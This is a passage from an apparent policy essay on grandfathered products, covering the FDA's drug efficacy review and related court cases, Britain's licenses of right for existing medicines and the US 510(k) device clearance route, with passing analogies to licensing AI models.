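On the same day, in *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals*, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the FDA can decide whether a drug is new, and that courts can review the decision afterward. Bentex and about 20 other firms sold versions of pentylenetetrazol, a stimulant that three panels had rated ineffective. The FDA had withdrawn the drug's three approved applications. The firms in the lawsuit had never held an application and wanted a court to decide whether they needed one.

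The FDA could handle perhaps 10 or 15 such trials a year. By May 1972 it had issued 102 final orders, which withdrew 452 applications and removed another 1,473 copies from the market. At 15 trials a year, trying those 1,925 products separately would have taken about 128 years. The U.S. Supreme Court also thought that separate trials would be unfair, because one firm would have to stop selling a drug while its competitors kept selling it until their own cases came up. In a companion case brought by the drug maker CIBA, the Court barred companies that had lost an appeal on the question from reopening it in a second lawsuit.

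### A lawsuit over delay

Companies complained that the FDA was acting too fast, while public health groups complained that it was hardly acting. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), the FDA had published 1,188 of the panels' 2,771 reports by December 1970. Its commissioner had expected to publish the rest by July 1971, but in February 1972 the agency had still not evaluated 814 reports.

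The FDA argued that it had discretion over which cases to pursue and when. Judge Bryant disagreed on most points. The statute says the Secretary "shall" withdraw approval on finding that substantial evidence is lacking, so the FDA had to start the procedure once it reached that conclusion. He therefore rejected the extra months that the agency gave companies to find better evidence after a weak rating. Congress had already given companies a two-year grace period, and he saw no basis for the FDA to add a longer one. He most harshly criticized the FDA's handling of drugs whose makers had not requested a hearing within the 30-day deadline. Withdrawing approval in those cases was a formality, yet the FDA had left many of the drugs on sale.

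The plaintiffs lost their argument that the FDA should have used its emergency power to suspend drugs that posed an imminent hazard. The judge treated this as a matter of judgment and found too little in the record to overrule the agency. The case suggests that outsiders can enforce a duty to complete a review more easily than force a suspension.

Bryant ordered the release of the remaining reports and said the court should set a deadline. The order that followed in October 1972 gave the FDA about four years to finish the program, but the agency missed that deadline too.

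### The two grandfather clauses

Congress had exempted some drugs from the start, in 1938 and again in 1962, by excluding them from the definition of "new".

| | 1938 clause | 1962 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which drugs qualify | Drugs that were subject to the earlier drug act of 1906 before the 1938 act passed | Drugs on sale on October 9, 1962 that experts generally recognized as safe and that no effective application covered |
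| What the clause exempts them from | Proof of safety and, after 1962, of effectiveness | Proof of effectiveness |
| What the seller must leave unchanged | The label's claims about how to use the drug | The drug's composition and labeling |

The 1962 clause seemed to reward companies that had avoided the FDA. A firm could claim the exemption if it had decided for itself that its drug was safe and never applied, while firms that had filed applications after 1938 held deemed licenses, which the agency could review and withdraw.

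USV Pharmaceutical tried to benefit from this. It sold nine products made from citrus bioflavonoid, an extract of fruit skins, for ailments including bleeding, high blood pressure and ulcerative colitis. One panel found no proof that such products worked for any medical use. USV had never held applications for two of the nine, and it argued that it had given up its applications for the other seven before the 1962 act passed. In 1961 it had written to the FDA that, as it remembered, these products were no longer considered new drugs, and it had stopped filing the required reports.

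The U.S. Supreme Court rejected USV's claim for all nine products. It read the clause as protecting only drugs that had never come under the new drug rules, so a company could not gain the exemption by withdrawing its application. Of the 43 applications companies had filed for bioflavonoids and related compounds, some were active in 1962 and some were not, but this had no bearing on whether the products worked. The Court also read "any drug" to mean the substance rather than one firm's product. A narrower reading would have exempted copies of a drug while regulating the original. Under the Court's reading, if any company had an effective application for a drug, no company's copy of it was exempt.

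The Court expected the exemption to matter mainly for nonprescription medicines made from old, established ingredients. In its policy guide on unapproved drugs, the FDA takes the view that few if any prescription drugs now on sale qualify, because they differ from the old ones in formula, strength, dosage form or labeling. A company must prove that its drug qualifies, which may require finding a label and a formula from before 1938. A drug maker puts its exemption at risk if it adds a use, updates a warning or changes a tablet, whereas owners of old power plants could run them for decades under theirs. A grandfather clause with such conditions covers fewer products over time, even if the regulator does nothing.

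### Copies and other unapproved drugs

In January 1968, more than five years before the *Bentex* decision, the FDA announced that it would apply the panels' findings to copies. Its rule covers any drug "identical, related or similar" to a reviewed one. That includes other brands, strengths and dosage forms, other salts of the same compound, and drugs with a related chemical structure or similar known effects. Each firm must check whether a published notice covers its products.

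The FDA had little choice but to put this duty on firms, because it did not know which drugs were on the market. The *Bentex* opinion notes that the 1962 act did not authorize a census of drugs. The Drug Listing Act of 1972 then required manufacturers to send the agency a list of all their drugs, with details of composition, labeling and advertising. The first lists were due in June 1973, almost seven years after the efficacy review began.

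A finding against a copy takes it off the market only if the firm complies or the FDA enforces the law. In 2006 the agency estimated that perhaps several thousand unapproved prescription drugs, with several hundred active ingredients, were still on sale. Some were copies of drugs whose cases were still open, and others were copies that firms kept selling after a case had closed. Some belonged to drug families that dated from before 1938 and that no panel had reviewed. Firms had launched others long after 1962 to imitate products the FDA already tolerated. Most were formally unlawful and stayed on sale because the FDA used its enforcement discretion.

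This tolerance was risky. In the early 1980s a company began selling E-Ferol, an unapproved injectable vitamin E for premature infants, and about 40 infants died after receiving it. The FDA then gave more attention to unapproved prescription drugs, but its staff still had to choose which ones to pursue.

Courts seldom interfere with that choice. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. The D.C. Circuit applied this rule to ineffective nonprescription drugs in *Cutler v. Hayes* (1987). It found that the statute did not clearly require the agency to bring cases against every violator, and thought it reasonable for an agency with limited resources to put drugs that threaten lives ahead of drugs that waste money. But it sent the plaintiffs' separate complaint about unreasonable delay back to the lower court. This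 is consistent with *Veneman*, in that a court may press an agency to reach a decision about a product but will rarely make it pursue the seller.

Open cases are now a small part of the problem. Karst reproduces an FDA list from March 2016 with 12 pending proceedings, and the FDA's current list has six entries.

| Product | Type of drug | Year in the docket number |
|---|---|---|
| Donnatal | Sedative with plant extracts, for bowel disorders | 1975 |
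| Donnatal Extentabs | Extended-release form of the same mixture | 1975 |
| Cetacaine | Mixture of three local anesthetics | 1975 |
| Estrogen-androgen combinations | Hormone mixtures, including Syntest tablets | 1976 (renumbered 1998) |
| Extended-release oral nitroglycerin | Long-acting nitrate for angina | 1977 |
| Amphetamines | Stimulants, for use in treating obesity | 1979 |

In 2016, all six were waiting for the FDA to rule on a request for a hearing. The agency had held clear authority to refuse weak requests since 1973, so the remaining delay has more to do with how it uses its staff than with any right the companies hold. However, some of these requests may contain studies good enough to make refusal difficult.

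### Colchicine and the cost of enforcement

In June 2006 the FDA started a more systematic effort, the Unapproved Drugs Initiative. It ranked unapproved drugs for action, putting those with safety risks, those without evidence of effectiveness and frauds near the top. To encourage companies to seek approval, the FDA would normally respond to one firm's approval by ordering other firms' unapproved versions of the drug off the market, usually after a grace period. The approved firm would then have the market to itself until another firm won approval. In September 2011 the FDA revised its guide, adding that any unapproved drug launched after that date could face action without warning.

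Colchicine shows that this could be expensive. Doctors have used the drug against gout for centuries, and American companies had long sold it as a cheap unapproved tablet. URL Pharma ran a one-week trial in fewer than 200 patients and studied how colchicine interacts with other medicines. In 2009 the FDA approved the company's version, Colcrys, and gave it three years of exclusivity for acute gout and seven for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease. In 2010 the FDA ordered other makers to stop selling unapproved single-ingredient colchicine tablets.

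The price rose more than fiftyfold, from about 9 cents a tablet to $4.85. A year's supply at two tablets a day went from about $66 to about $3,540. In return, patients got evidence from the trial that a low dose relieved gout attacks about as well as the traditional high dose, with far fewer side effects, and a new label with warnings about dangerous combinations with other drugs, including the common antibiotic clarithromycin. But the public could have funded a trial of that size for much less than it paid in higher prices.

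Colchicine's price rose because the government rewarded the company that paid for the evidence by removing its competitors. Licensing does not require a monopoly, and under the efficacy review every manufacturer could rely on a public finding that an old drug worked. A legislature that wants old products tested can fund the studies publicly or require all the sellers to share the cost. If it relies on exclusivity instead, users pay for the evidence through higher prices, and the total they pay grows with the product's popularity.

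The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, ended the initiative in November 2020, blaming it for higher prices and shortages. A new administration withdrew that decision in May 2021, and the FDA went back to choosing targets by risk.

### Oral phenylephrine and the nonprescription review

By contrast, an FDA review approved phenylephrine, a decongestant in many cold medicines, on weak evidence, and the approval then proved very hard to undo. The FDA began this review of nonprescription drugs in 1972, separately from the Academy's study.

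Only about a quarter of the 420 nonprescription drugs sampled in the Academy's study had proved effective. The D.C. Circuit explains that the FDA decided to review ingredients because the market held hundreds of thousands of nonprescription products but relatively few active ingredients. For each type of medicine, an expert panel proposed a monograph, which is a public rule that lists acceptable ingredients, doses and labels. The FDA published the proposal for comment, then a tentative version, then a final one. Ingredients fell into three categories: acceptable, unacceptable, and too poorly studied to classify. The FDA at first planned to let companies keep selling the third group after the final rule if they were running more tests, but a court struck that down in 1979 because the statute did not allow unproven drugs to be sold indefinitely.

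Any company can sell a product that fits a monograph without applying for approval or having to defend that product. The monograph works like the general permits described earlier.

*Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* (DePeau-Wilson, 2025) describes the evidence considered by the panel on cold medicines. Between 1972 and 1976, its nine members examined 14 studies of oral phenylephrine. Twelve measured whether the drug worked, and seven of those had positive results. Sterling-Winthrop, which sold the drug, had sponsored six of the seven. The panel called phenylephrine safe and effective. The FDA tentatively accepted this conclusion in 1985, although it acknowledged that the data were not strong, and included the drug in the final monograph in 1994.

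Few people had reason to re-examine phenylephrine until 2005, when Congress moved a rival decongestant, pseudoephedrine, behind the pharmacy counter because people were using it to make methamphetamine. Companies reformulated their cold medicines with phenylephrine, and customers complained to pharmacists that the new versions did not work. Two researchers at the University of Florida, Randy Hatton and Leslie Hendeles, had to file a freedom of information request to see the unpublished studies behind the panel's decision. They pooled the placebo-controlled trials and found that the standard 10-milligram dose did not significantly reduce resistance to airflow in the nose. One laboratory had run five of the twelve effectiveness studies. The FDA later found signs of unreliable data in one of that laboratory's studies and serious flaws in the methods of another.

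The researchers petitioned the FDA in 2007 to reconsider the dose and to end approval for children under 12. Its advisory committee voted 11 to 1 that the evidence suggested the standard dose might be effective, and 9 to 3 that higher doses needed more research. Companies then ran trials in which even 40 milligrams did no better than a placebo. Hatton and Hendeles filed a second petition in 2015, asking for complete removal. The committee did not take up the question again until September 2023, when it voted unanimously that the drug was ineffective at the standard dose.

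In its briefing papers for that meeting, the FDA cited the lack of safety problems and the significant effect of removal on industry. About half of American households had bought a phenylephrine product in the previous year, and sales came to $1.8 billion. The agency had moved much faster in 2000 against phenylpropanolamine, a decongestant in the same monograph, after researchers linked it to strokes in women. DePeau-Wilson suspects that a 2020 law that simplified the process for changing monographs helped revive the phenylephrine case.

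Unlike the makers of old prescription drugs, phenylephrine's sellers also had nothing further to prove once the drug was in the monograph, so two academics had to assemble the case against it in their own time. Their success was unusual, since the FDA granted in full only 10 of the 265 petitions it resolved between 2008 and 2023.

In November 2024 the FDA proposed to remove oral phenylephrine from the monograph as a nasal decongestant. The proposal was not final when DePeau-Wilson wrote in 2025. Companies can lawfully sell the drug under the monograph until a final FDA order takes effect.

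## Britain's automatic licenses for existing medicines

Many of the unapproved drugs that the FDA tolerated had never been approved, so the agency had no approval to withdraw. Britain largely avoided this problem by licensing the medicines already on sale when it began to license medicines in 1971. It did so without testing them and planned to review them afterwards.

Britain's first response to thalidomide was a voluntary scheme. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, explains that the government set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs in 1963 to evaluate medicines before and after they went on sale. The *Medicines Act 1968* then required companies to have a product license to market a medicine, and the licensing authority had to consider the medicine's safety, efficacy and quality before granting one. The authority was formally a group of health and agriculture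 ministers, but civil servants in the health department's Medicines Division did most of the work.

### How existing medicines got their licenses

When licensing began on September 1, 1971, a company could keep selling a medicine it had sold before without a license if the medicine was still on the market and doctors, pharmacists or the public generally knew that it was available. This exemption lasted until ministers ended it by order. Before then, the company could apply for a "license of right" by stating the medicine's specification and uses and proving that it qualified for the exemption. The authority then had to grant the license. Under section 27 of the *Medicines Act 1968*, the usual tests of safety, efficacy and quality did not apply.

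Delays by the authority favored the company. If the authority raised no objection within three months, it had to grant the license as if the company had proved everything in its application. If it had not granted the license by the time the exemption ended, the law treated the medicine as licensed.

The license was therefore close to automatic, but companies had to claim it by July 1, 1972. Keith Joseph, the minister responsible for health, told Parliament that companies had applied for licenses for some 52,000 human medicines in the last three months (Hansard 1973). The authority granted fewer. Ministers gave the total as 36,000 in 1978 and as about 39,000 from 1983 onward. *Study of Control of Medicines* (Evans and Cunliffe 1987), a review of the licensing system for ministers, also uses the higher figure. Both totals exceed the number of distinct drugs because Britain separately licensed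 each strength and formulation of each brand.

The applications also gave the authority a list of the medicines on sale. The FDA had no such list of American medicines until 1973. The British list soon went out of date, because companies did not have to report that they had stopped selling a medicine.

### The power to suspend

The authority could suspend, revoke or vary a license of right on almost all the same grounds as any other product license. It could act if the application had been false or incomplete, or if the company had broken the license's terms or failed without reasonable excuse to supply information the authority demanded. It could also act if the medicine could "no longer be regarded" as safe or efficacious for its stated uses. Those words fit awkwardly with a license of right, since no authority had ever judged the medicine safe or efficacious. A company could have argued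 that nothing about its product had changed, much as Upjohn argued that the FDA had no new information about Panalba.

In an ordinary case, the authority had to consult an expert committee before suspending a license over safety, efficacy or quality. Under schedule 2 of the *Medicines Act 1968*, the procedure ran as follows:

1. If the committee thought it might advise suspension, it notified the company and offered it a hearing or the chance to respond in writing.
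2. The committee reported to the authority, which sent the company any advice to suspend, with the reasons.
3. The company could then take its case to the Medicines Commission, a more senior advisory body, which also reported to the authority.
4. If the authority wanted to depart from the advice, it had to offer the company another hearing, before a person it appointed.

In an urgent case, the authority could skip the ordinary procedure and immediately suspend a license for up to three months if that appeared necessary for safety. It then had to report the suspension to the expert committee. If the ordinary procedure was still unfinished when the three months ended, the authority could extend the suspension by up to three months at a time. This safety test was easier to meet than the American "imminent hazard" test, but neither could be used against a medicine that was harmless but did not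 work. The schedule remained law until August 14, 2012, when the Human Medicines Regulations repealed it (*Medicines Act 1968*).

These powers applied to existing medicines only from 1972, when the authority granted the licenses of right. Until then, the medicines were exempt and had no license to suspend. Once they were licensed, the authority could have stopped the sale of any of them within a day, without first proving in court that the medicine had harmed anyone. In the gas heater example, the Heater Office could have suspended Alder's license as soon as the doctors reported the poisonings.

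The authority rarely used its formal powers against licenses of right in the early years. Roland Moyle, a health minister, said in Hansard (1978) that it had taken formal action to remove a product completely from the market on safety or efficacy grounds in only three cases. He did not name the products.

Every license also expired after five years unless the authority renewed it. As the act was written, a renewal application had to meet the ordinary tests of safety, efficacy and quality, so the burden of proof could have shifted to the companies in 1977. But the authority could hardly have assessed tens of thousands of medicines at once. It gave every company the chance to renew, and about 22,000 licenses of right were still in force a year later.

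### The Committee on the Review of Medicines

*Drug Safety Control in the UK* (1971), published a few months before licensing began, described plans for urgent reviews of any drugs that caused concern and systematic reviews of the rest. The systematic review took four years to start. The government circulated proposals in December 1974 and set up an expert advisory body, the Committee on the Review of Medicines, in 1975.

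David Owen, then a health minister, set out the plan in Hansard (1975). Officials would group medicines by the uses companies promoted them for, and would review three large groups at a time with the committee's advice. They started with anti-inflammatory drugs for rheumatism and similar conditions, painkillers, and drugs that act on the mind, such as tranquilizers and antidepressants. These groups contained some 4,000 products, and Owen said they were heavily used and carried a high degree of possible hazard. Officials would also assess smaller groups that posed particular problems, beginning with anabolic steroids, antibiotics for the ear or nose, and slimming aids.

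In 1975 the department wrote to license holders for basic details of their products. It later set deadlines for companies to send data on particular batches of medicines. David Mellor, a later health minister, explained that reviewers weighed risks against benefits on the available evidence for the uses a company claimed (Hansard, 1989). This standard appears more lenient than the American rule, which required controlled studies. *Orphans in the Market* notes that British regulators were generally more flexible about efficacy and left more to doctors' discretion.

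The government wanted to finish the review by the end of 1983. By July 1978, officials had sent out 42 review letters, mostly about painkillers and antidepressants, covering ingredients in 1,500 products. The review had produced final recommendations on 128 products in about three years. At that pace, the remaining 22,000 licenses would have taken some 500 years. The American panels had finished in three years. Moyle conceded in Hansard (1978) that the review would probably miss its target.

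Reviewing one group at a time also meant that a dangerous medicine in a late group could wait years for attention. In 1979 the department added a quicker check of products from any group, so that potentially hazardous ones could be reviewed sooner. According to Hansard (1980), officials had checked about 4,500 products this way by January 1980, but some 19,500 still needed a full or partial review. The quick check would have been more useful in 1972, before the detailed work began.

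A European directive then required member states to review existing proprietary medicines, those sold under a brand name, by 1990, a deadline British ministers could not move. The government published a program for the review in 1981. In December 1983 Kenneth Clarke, the health minister, reported in Hansard (1983) that about 10,000 medicines remained to be reviewed under the directive. Work was under way on 1,600, companies had until August 31, 1984 to send data on another 2,600, and the department was adding staff. By 1987, Evans and Cunliffe thought the committee was well on course and recommended disbanding it in 1990.

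### What happened to the licenses

Companies gave up most of the licenses of right that disappeared. Parliament received several overlapping counts, which do not all cover the same licenses.

| Period | Licenses counted | Given up or lapsed | Ended by formal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 to July 1978 | Licenses of right | About 14,000 | Three products removed completely |
| Six years to about the end of 1985 | Licenses of right | 5,185 | 47 revoked |
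| January 1979 to January 1988 | All product licenses | 15,645 | 105 products with licenses suspended or revoked |

Of the first 14,000 licenses to end, almost 11,000 ended after the department asked companies for more data, and about 3,000 ended when companies did not renew them in 1977. Moyle said that in most of the 11,000 cases the company had apparently stopped selling the product already, or the product had never needed a license. The request therefore mainly removed unused or unnecessary licenses, rather than bad medicines from the market. This was still useful because reviewers did not have to spend time on those products.

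Some companies probably did withdraw medicines they could not defend. Tony Newton, another health minister, said in Hansard (1988) that companies had surrendered some licenses after concern about safety. Companies did not have to give a reason, so nobody could say how many. Refusals were also rare among new medicines. Hansard (1978) records that companies made 4,000 ordinary applications between September 1971 and the end of 1977, of which the authority granted 2,342 and refused 103, while companies withdrew 850.

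By March 1989, reviewers had assessed about 3,360 medicines. About 3,205 stayed on the market and about 160 did not, a removal rate of roughly 5 percent. These figures exclude medicines that companies withdrew themselves and do not show how many of the remaining products had to change their formulas or claims. About 31 percent of products failed the American review. The lower British rate does not necessarily mean that British medicines were better, because many weak products may have left the market before review and the British standard of evidence was probably lower. The British regulator later said that it had reviewed most types of medicine by the early 1990s and had either given each product a full license or revoked its license of right.

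### Criticism of the system

Jack Ashley, a Labour member of Parliament, spent years pressing ministers on the pace of the review. In 1980 he asked how many of the drugs had yet to face "rigorous checks". George Young, a minister, replied that the review by groups was continuing and that the quicker check was bringing potentially hazardous products forward. Putting those products first was reasonable, but the government had not paid for a fast review. It spent an estimated £600,000 on the review in the year to August 1977 and £520,000 in the next, or roughly £25 a year for each license still in force.

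The Medicines Division also had to handle a growing number of applications for new medicines. In 1987 it had about 300 staff, only 24 of them doctors. Evans and Cunliffe praised its experts' decisions but found an inaccurate database, too few experienced doctors and pharmacists, and no reliable way to find a file in the building. Appeals took up more time. They counted 47 hearings and 148 written appeals before the review committee between 1982 and 1987. This was a small number for thousands of products, but each appeal customarily required two new assessors to go through the data again. A company that lost could appeal to the Medicines Commission, which brought in two more.

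A license of right could also make an untested medicine look officially approved. Advertisements to doctors had to give the product license number, which a medicine had whether or not anyone had assessed it. Consumer groups complained to Evans and Cunliffe of undue secrecy about the grounds for licensing decisions, and some wanted the authority to publish a summary of its reasons for each one. Evans and Cunliffe rejected the idea as too much effort for too little benefit, and argued that expert advice and ministers' accountability to Parliament were enough. Their reply does not address licenses of right, which the authority granted without assessing the medicines. A statement on the label that nobody had yet reviewed the product would have solved much of the problem at little cost, and a similar statement would do the same for an AI model with a deemed license.

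About 6,300 of the 16,000 licenses of right that remained in 1983 were outside the European directive and its deadline, and most of these were for homeopathic products. Clarke said that officials would examine particular cases if patient safety required it. Evans and Cunliffe thought it "fruitless" to require product licenses for remedies that the usual scientific methods could not assess, and suggested other controls, such as inspecting their manufacture. The products nevertheless kept their licenses. In *The end of Product Licences of Right*, the Nightingale Collaboration, a group that campaigns against misleading health claims, complained that the products had enjoyed a "free ride" for 42 years. The regulator said that it had envisaged licenses of right as temporary.

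## Medical devices sold before 1976 and the copies that followed them

Britain gave licenses to its existing medicines and postponed the review. In 1976 the US Congress also postponed the review of existing medical devices, but it exempted the riskiest ones instead of licensing them. The exemption extended to new devices that resembled the old ones, and the FDA did not finish dealing with it until 2019.

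Before 1976 a company could sell a heart pacemaker without showing the government that it worked. A federal study group reported in 1970 that medical devices had injured about 10,000 people in ten years, more than 700 of them fatally. O'Reilly (2019) took part in the negotiations over the 1976 law as a junior lawyer for the industry. In *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*, he writes that Congress moved slowly until some General Electric pacemakers failed in 1973, killing patients in Florida. The congressman who took up the issue came from that state.

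### Three classes and an exemption

The *Medical Device Amendments of 1976*, which became law on May 28, told the FDA to sort every type of device into one of three classes:

- Class I covers simple devices, such as tongue depressors, for which general rules on matters like manufacturing are enough.
- Class II covers devices, such as powered bone drills, that also need more specific requirements.
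- Class III covers devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, that sustain life or could cause serious harm, and that the FDA knows too little about to control by rules alone. These need premarket approval.

To get premarket approval, a company must submit evidence, usually including clinical data, that gives reasonable assurance its device is safe and effective. In *PMA Approvals*, the FDA describes such an approval as "in effect, a private license".

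Class III devices already on sale did not need this license until the FDA issued a regulation requiring applications for that type of device. Before issuing the final regulation, the agency had to publish a proposal with findings on the device's risks and benefits, take comments, and consider any request to move the device to a lower class. Sellers then had at least 90 days to apply. A seller that applied in time could keep selling during the review, but had to stop if the FDA refused approval.

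The burden of proof therefore shifted to the seller only after the FDA had completed its own procedure. The act required the agency to call for these applications eventually, but set no deadline. In the meantime, the FDA could ban a device that was deceptive or posed an unreasonable and substantial risk. From 1990 it could also order a company to stop distributing a device if there was a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, but under both powers the FDA had to show the danger.

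### Substantial equivalence

The act automatically put every device that was not on sale by May 28, 1976 into class III. Even a new tongue depressor would then have needed premarket approval, so Congress made an exception for new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to an existing type. The exception also kept the makers of devices already on sale from monopolizing the market while newcomers sought approval, as the Supreme Court explained in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). In the gas heater example, Birch could have sold its heater without a license by showing that it was much like Alder's.

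A company that wants to use this route notifies the FDA, under section 510(k) of the statute, 90 days before it plans to start selling. *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how the FDA then decides:

1. The company names a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market and does not need premarket approval.
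2. The FDA asks whether the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. If not, the two are not equivalent.
3. It asks whether they have the same technological characteristics. If so, it skips the next step.
4. If the technology differs, it asks whether the difference raises new types of questions about safety or effectiveness. If so, the devices are not equivalent.
5. It decides whether the description of the device, with performance data where needed, shows equivalence. If so, it clears the device for sale.

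A device that is not substantially equivalent to a predicate needs premarket approval, unless the FDA moves it to a lower class. Clearance usually requires no clinical data. It means that the new device is about as safe and effective as its predicate, so it provides little evidence of safety or effectiveness if nobody has tested the predicate.

Clearance is also far cheaper. In fiscal year 2005 the FDA spent an average of about $18,200 to review a request for clearance and about $870,000 to review an application for premarket approval. In 2009 the standard fee was $3,693 for clearance and $200,725 for approval, so companies had a strong reason to design products that resembled old ones. Clearance was still not guaranteed. Between 2003 and 2007 the FDA cleared 90 percent of the submissions for class I and II devices, but only 67 percent of those for class III.

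The predicate could be a newer device. The 1976 act required only equivalence to "another device within such type", and the FDA accepted predicates that it had cleared by comparison with earlier devices. GAO notes that a company in 2008 could compare its product with the twentieth version of a device from before 1976. Small changes can add up along such a chain. If each version of an implant were 5 percent larger than the last, the tenth new version would be 63 percent larger than the original, even though no reviewer would have compared two devices that differed by more than 5 percent.

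O'Reilly writes that the people who negotiated the law meant substantial equivalence to be temporary. They expected most new devices to reach the market through frequent, efficient petitions to reclassify them, but the FDA did not get the money it needed to carry out the law.

Surgical mesh shows how long the chains became. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. A mesh could also be sold for a different part of the body than its ancestors were. According to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, makers of pelvic mesh relied on the earlier ProteGen sling, whose own predicate was Mersilene, a hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. In 2016 the FDA moved mesh for repairing prolapsed pelvic organs through the vagina from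 class II to class III.

### The metal-on-metal hip

In a metal-on-metal hip implant, a metal ball turns in a metal cup, and the rubbing releases metal particles that can damage the surrounding tissue. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such implant, DePuy's ASR XL, back through 95 devices and more than five decades to three hips used before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had long since discontinued all three because patients with them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013).

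According to the FDA's proposal in the Federal Register (2013), an expert panel recommended class II for metal-on-metal hips in 1982. The FDA disagreed and put them in class III in September 1987, so it could have required applications from 1990. In 1994 it listed them among the devices that posed an unreasonably high risk and planned to propose a regulation by 1996, but it did not do so. In August 2001 a second panel voted 5 to 2 to keep the hips in class III because the clinical and laboratory evidence was too thin to justify a lower class. The FDA agreed and in 2002 rejected a petition to reclassify them, but it still did not require applications. It received another petition in 2005. In fiscal years 2003 through 2007, it cleared 20 submissions for new metal-on-metal hips.

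The ASR XL followed in July 2008, without a clinical study. Each of its main features had appeared in an earlier hip implant, but no earlier implant had combined them all. Two months later Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were having to replace the ASR XL at a high rate. Surgeons in England and Wales had used it for at least five years by 2010, when their registry put the rate of repeat surgery within five years at about 13 percent, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010.

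Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the difference was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. The laboratory tests that companies submitted for clearance did not reveal it, and the FDA reports in *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* that failed hips had worn more than those tests predicted. An earlier call for applications would have made a good trial more likely, but not certain. Redberg herself told UCSF (2013) that premarket approval does not always involve randomized trials.

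On February 18, 2016, the FDA finally called for premarket approval applications, giving sellers until May 18 to apply (*Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Total Metal-on-Metal Semi-Constrained Hip*, 2016). The agency had expected seven applications but has approved none, so no company can now lawfully sell a metal-on-metal total hip in the United States. The FDA did not have to prove that any particular implant was dangerous. The standard could be met, since two metal-on-metal resurfacing systems, which cap the top of the thighbone instead of replacing it, have won approval with clinical data (*Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant Systems*).

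### How long the calls took

More than 170 types of class III device started out under the comparison route, according to the FDA's *515 Program Initiative*. By 1988 the agency had called for applications for only nine types.

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 gave the FDA until December 1, 1995 to collect evidence from the sellers of each remaining type and decide whether the type belonged in class III. The FDA then had 12 months to draw up a schedule for requesting applications for the types that did, but the act set no deadline for the requests themselves. The act also widened the range of controls the FDA could use for class II, which made it easier to move devices down from class III to class II.

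In 1994 the FDA divided 117 device types into three groups. Within the group it thought likely to need approval, it gave priority to 15 types that posed an unreasonably high risk. GAO checked the status of all 117 as of October 2008.

| Category in the 1994 plan | Types | Moved to a lower class | Applications required | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to need approval, high priority | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
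| Likely to need approval, other types | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Likely to move to a lower class | 31 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Rarely used | 44 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
| Total | 117 | 45 | 53 | 19 |

The FDA was less active than its total of 53 calls for applications suggests, because 39 of them concerned devices that were rarely in use and probably met little resistance. Among the other 73 device types, the FDA had called for applications for only 14 in 14 years. Two of the four high-risk types still unresolved were metal-on-metal hip implants.

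The FDA kept clearing new devices under the exemption. In fiscal years 2003 through 2007 it cleared 228 submissions for class III devices, covering 24 types. In its databases, the FDA marked 66 percent of them as implantable, life-sustaining or of significant risk, compared with 25 percent of cleared class II submissions. GAO recommended that the FDA promptly reclassify each remaining type or require approval for it. The health department agreed but gave no date, citing limited resources and competing priorities.

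In late 2009 the FDA began a program to deal with the 26 types it counted as remaining. GAO's figure of 19 is lower because it covers only the types in the 1994 plan. In July 2012 Congress let the FDA act by administrative order instead of by regulation, though the agency had to consult an expert panel on each type. The FDA's *515 Project Status* shows that it settled seven types by regulation before the change and the other 19 by order between 2013 and 2019. The FDA kept ten of the 26 in class III, moved ten to a lower class, and split the other six between classes according to the device's use or technology. It made the last decision, on devices that stimulate the brain with a weak electric current, in December 2019, 43 years after the 1976 law.

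The FDA had to complete a long procedure to end the exemption for a type of device, but could add a product to it through a routine review. Sellers lost nothing while they waited for the FDA to act, and each clearance added another product that ending the exemption would disrupt. Congress could have ended the exemption on a fixed date or barred new products from relying on untested ones. Lawmakers would face the second choice again with AI models derived from exempt ones.

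### The Institute of Medicine's judgment

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the same National Academies that had reviewed old drugs in the 1960s, to assess the clearance route. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, the committee's July 2011 report, concluded that clearance generally does not establish that a device is safe and effective, because it rests on comparison with predicates that nobody had systematically assessed. The committee thought no adjustment could fix this and advised the FDA to design a replacement that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterward. It did not claim that cleared devices were generally unsafe.

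Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, replied that the agency should keep the route but was open to improving it. AdvaMed, the main industry association, said the report's conclusions did not deserve serious consideration and that the committee wanted to replace the existing system with an untested one. Industry groups had already told GAO that clearance was rigorous and let the FDA ask for whatever information it needed.

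The industry's case is stronger for moderate-risk devices than for implants like the ASR XL. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3 percent of devices name a recalled predicate. If recalls are a fair guide, few devices rely on a predicate with a known safety problem. But this does not answer the committee's objection, because a predicate can be ineffective without being recalled. The estimate may also miss recalled devices further back in the chain.

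In February 2012, Shuren objected that the law required the FDA to accept a predicate even if its maker had withdrawn it, unless the agency or a court had ordered it off the market. Other companies could therefore still copy a bad device that its maker had quietly withdrawn.

Congress kept the clearance route. Most submissions are for class II devices, which never needed premarket approval, so the end of the class III list in 2019 did not affect them.

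## Chemicals exempted in 1976 and reviewed after 2016

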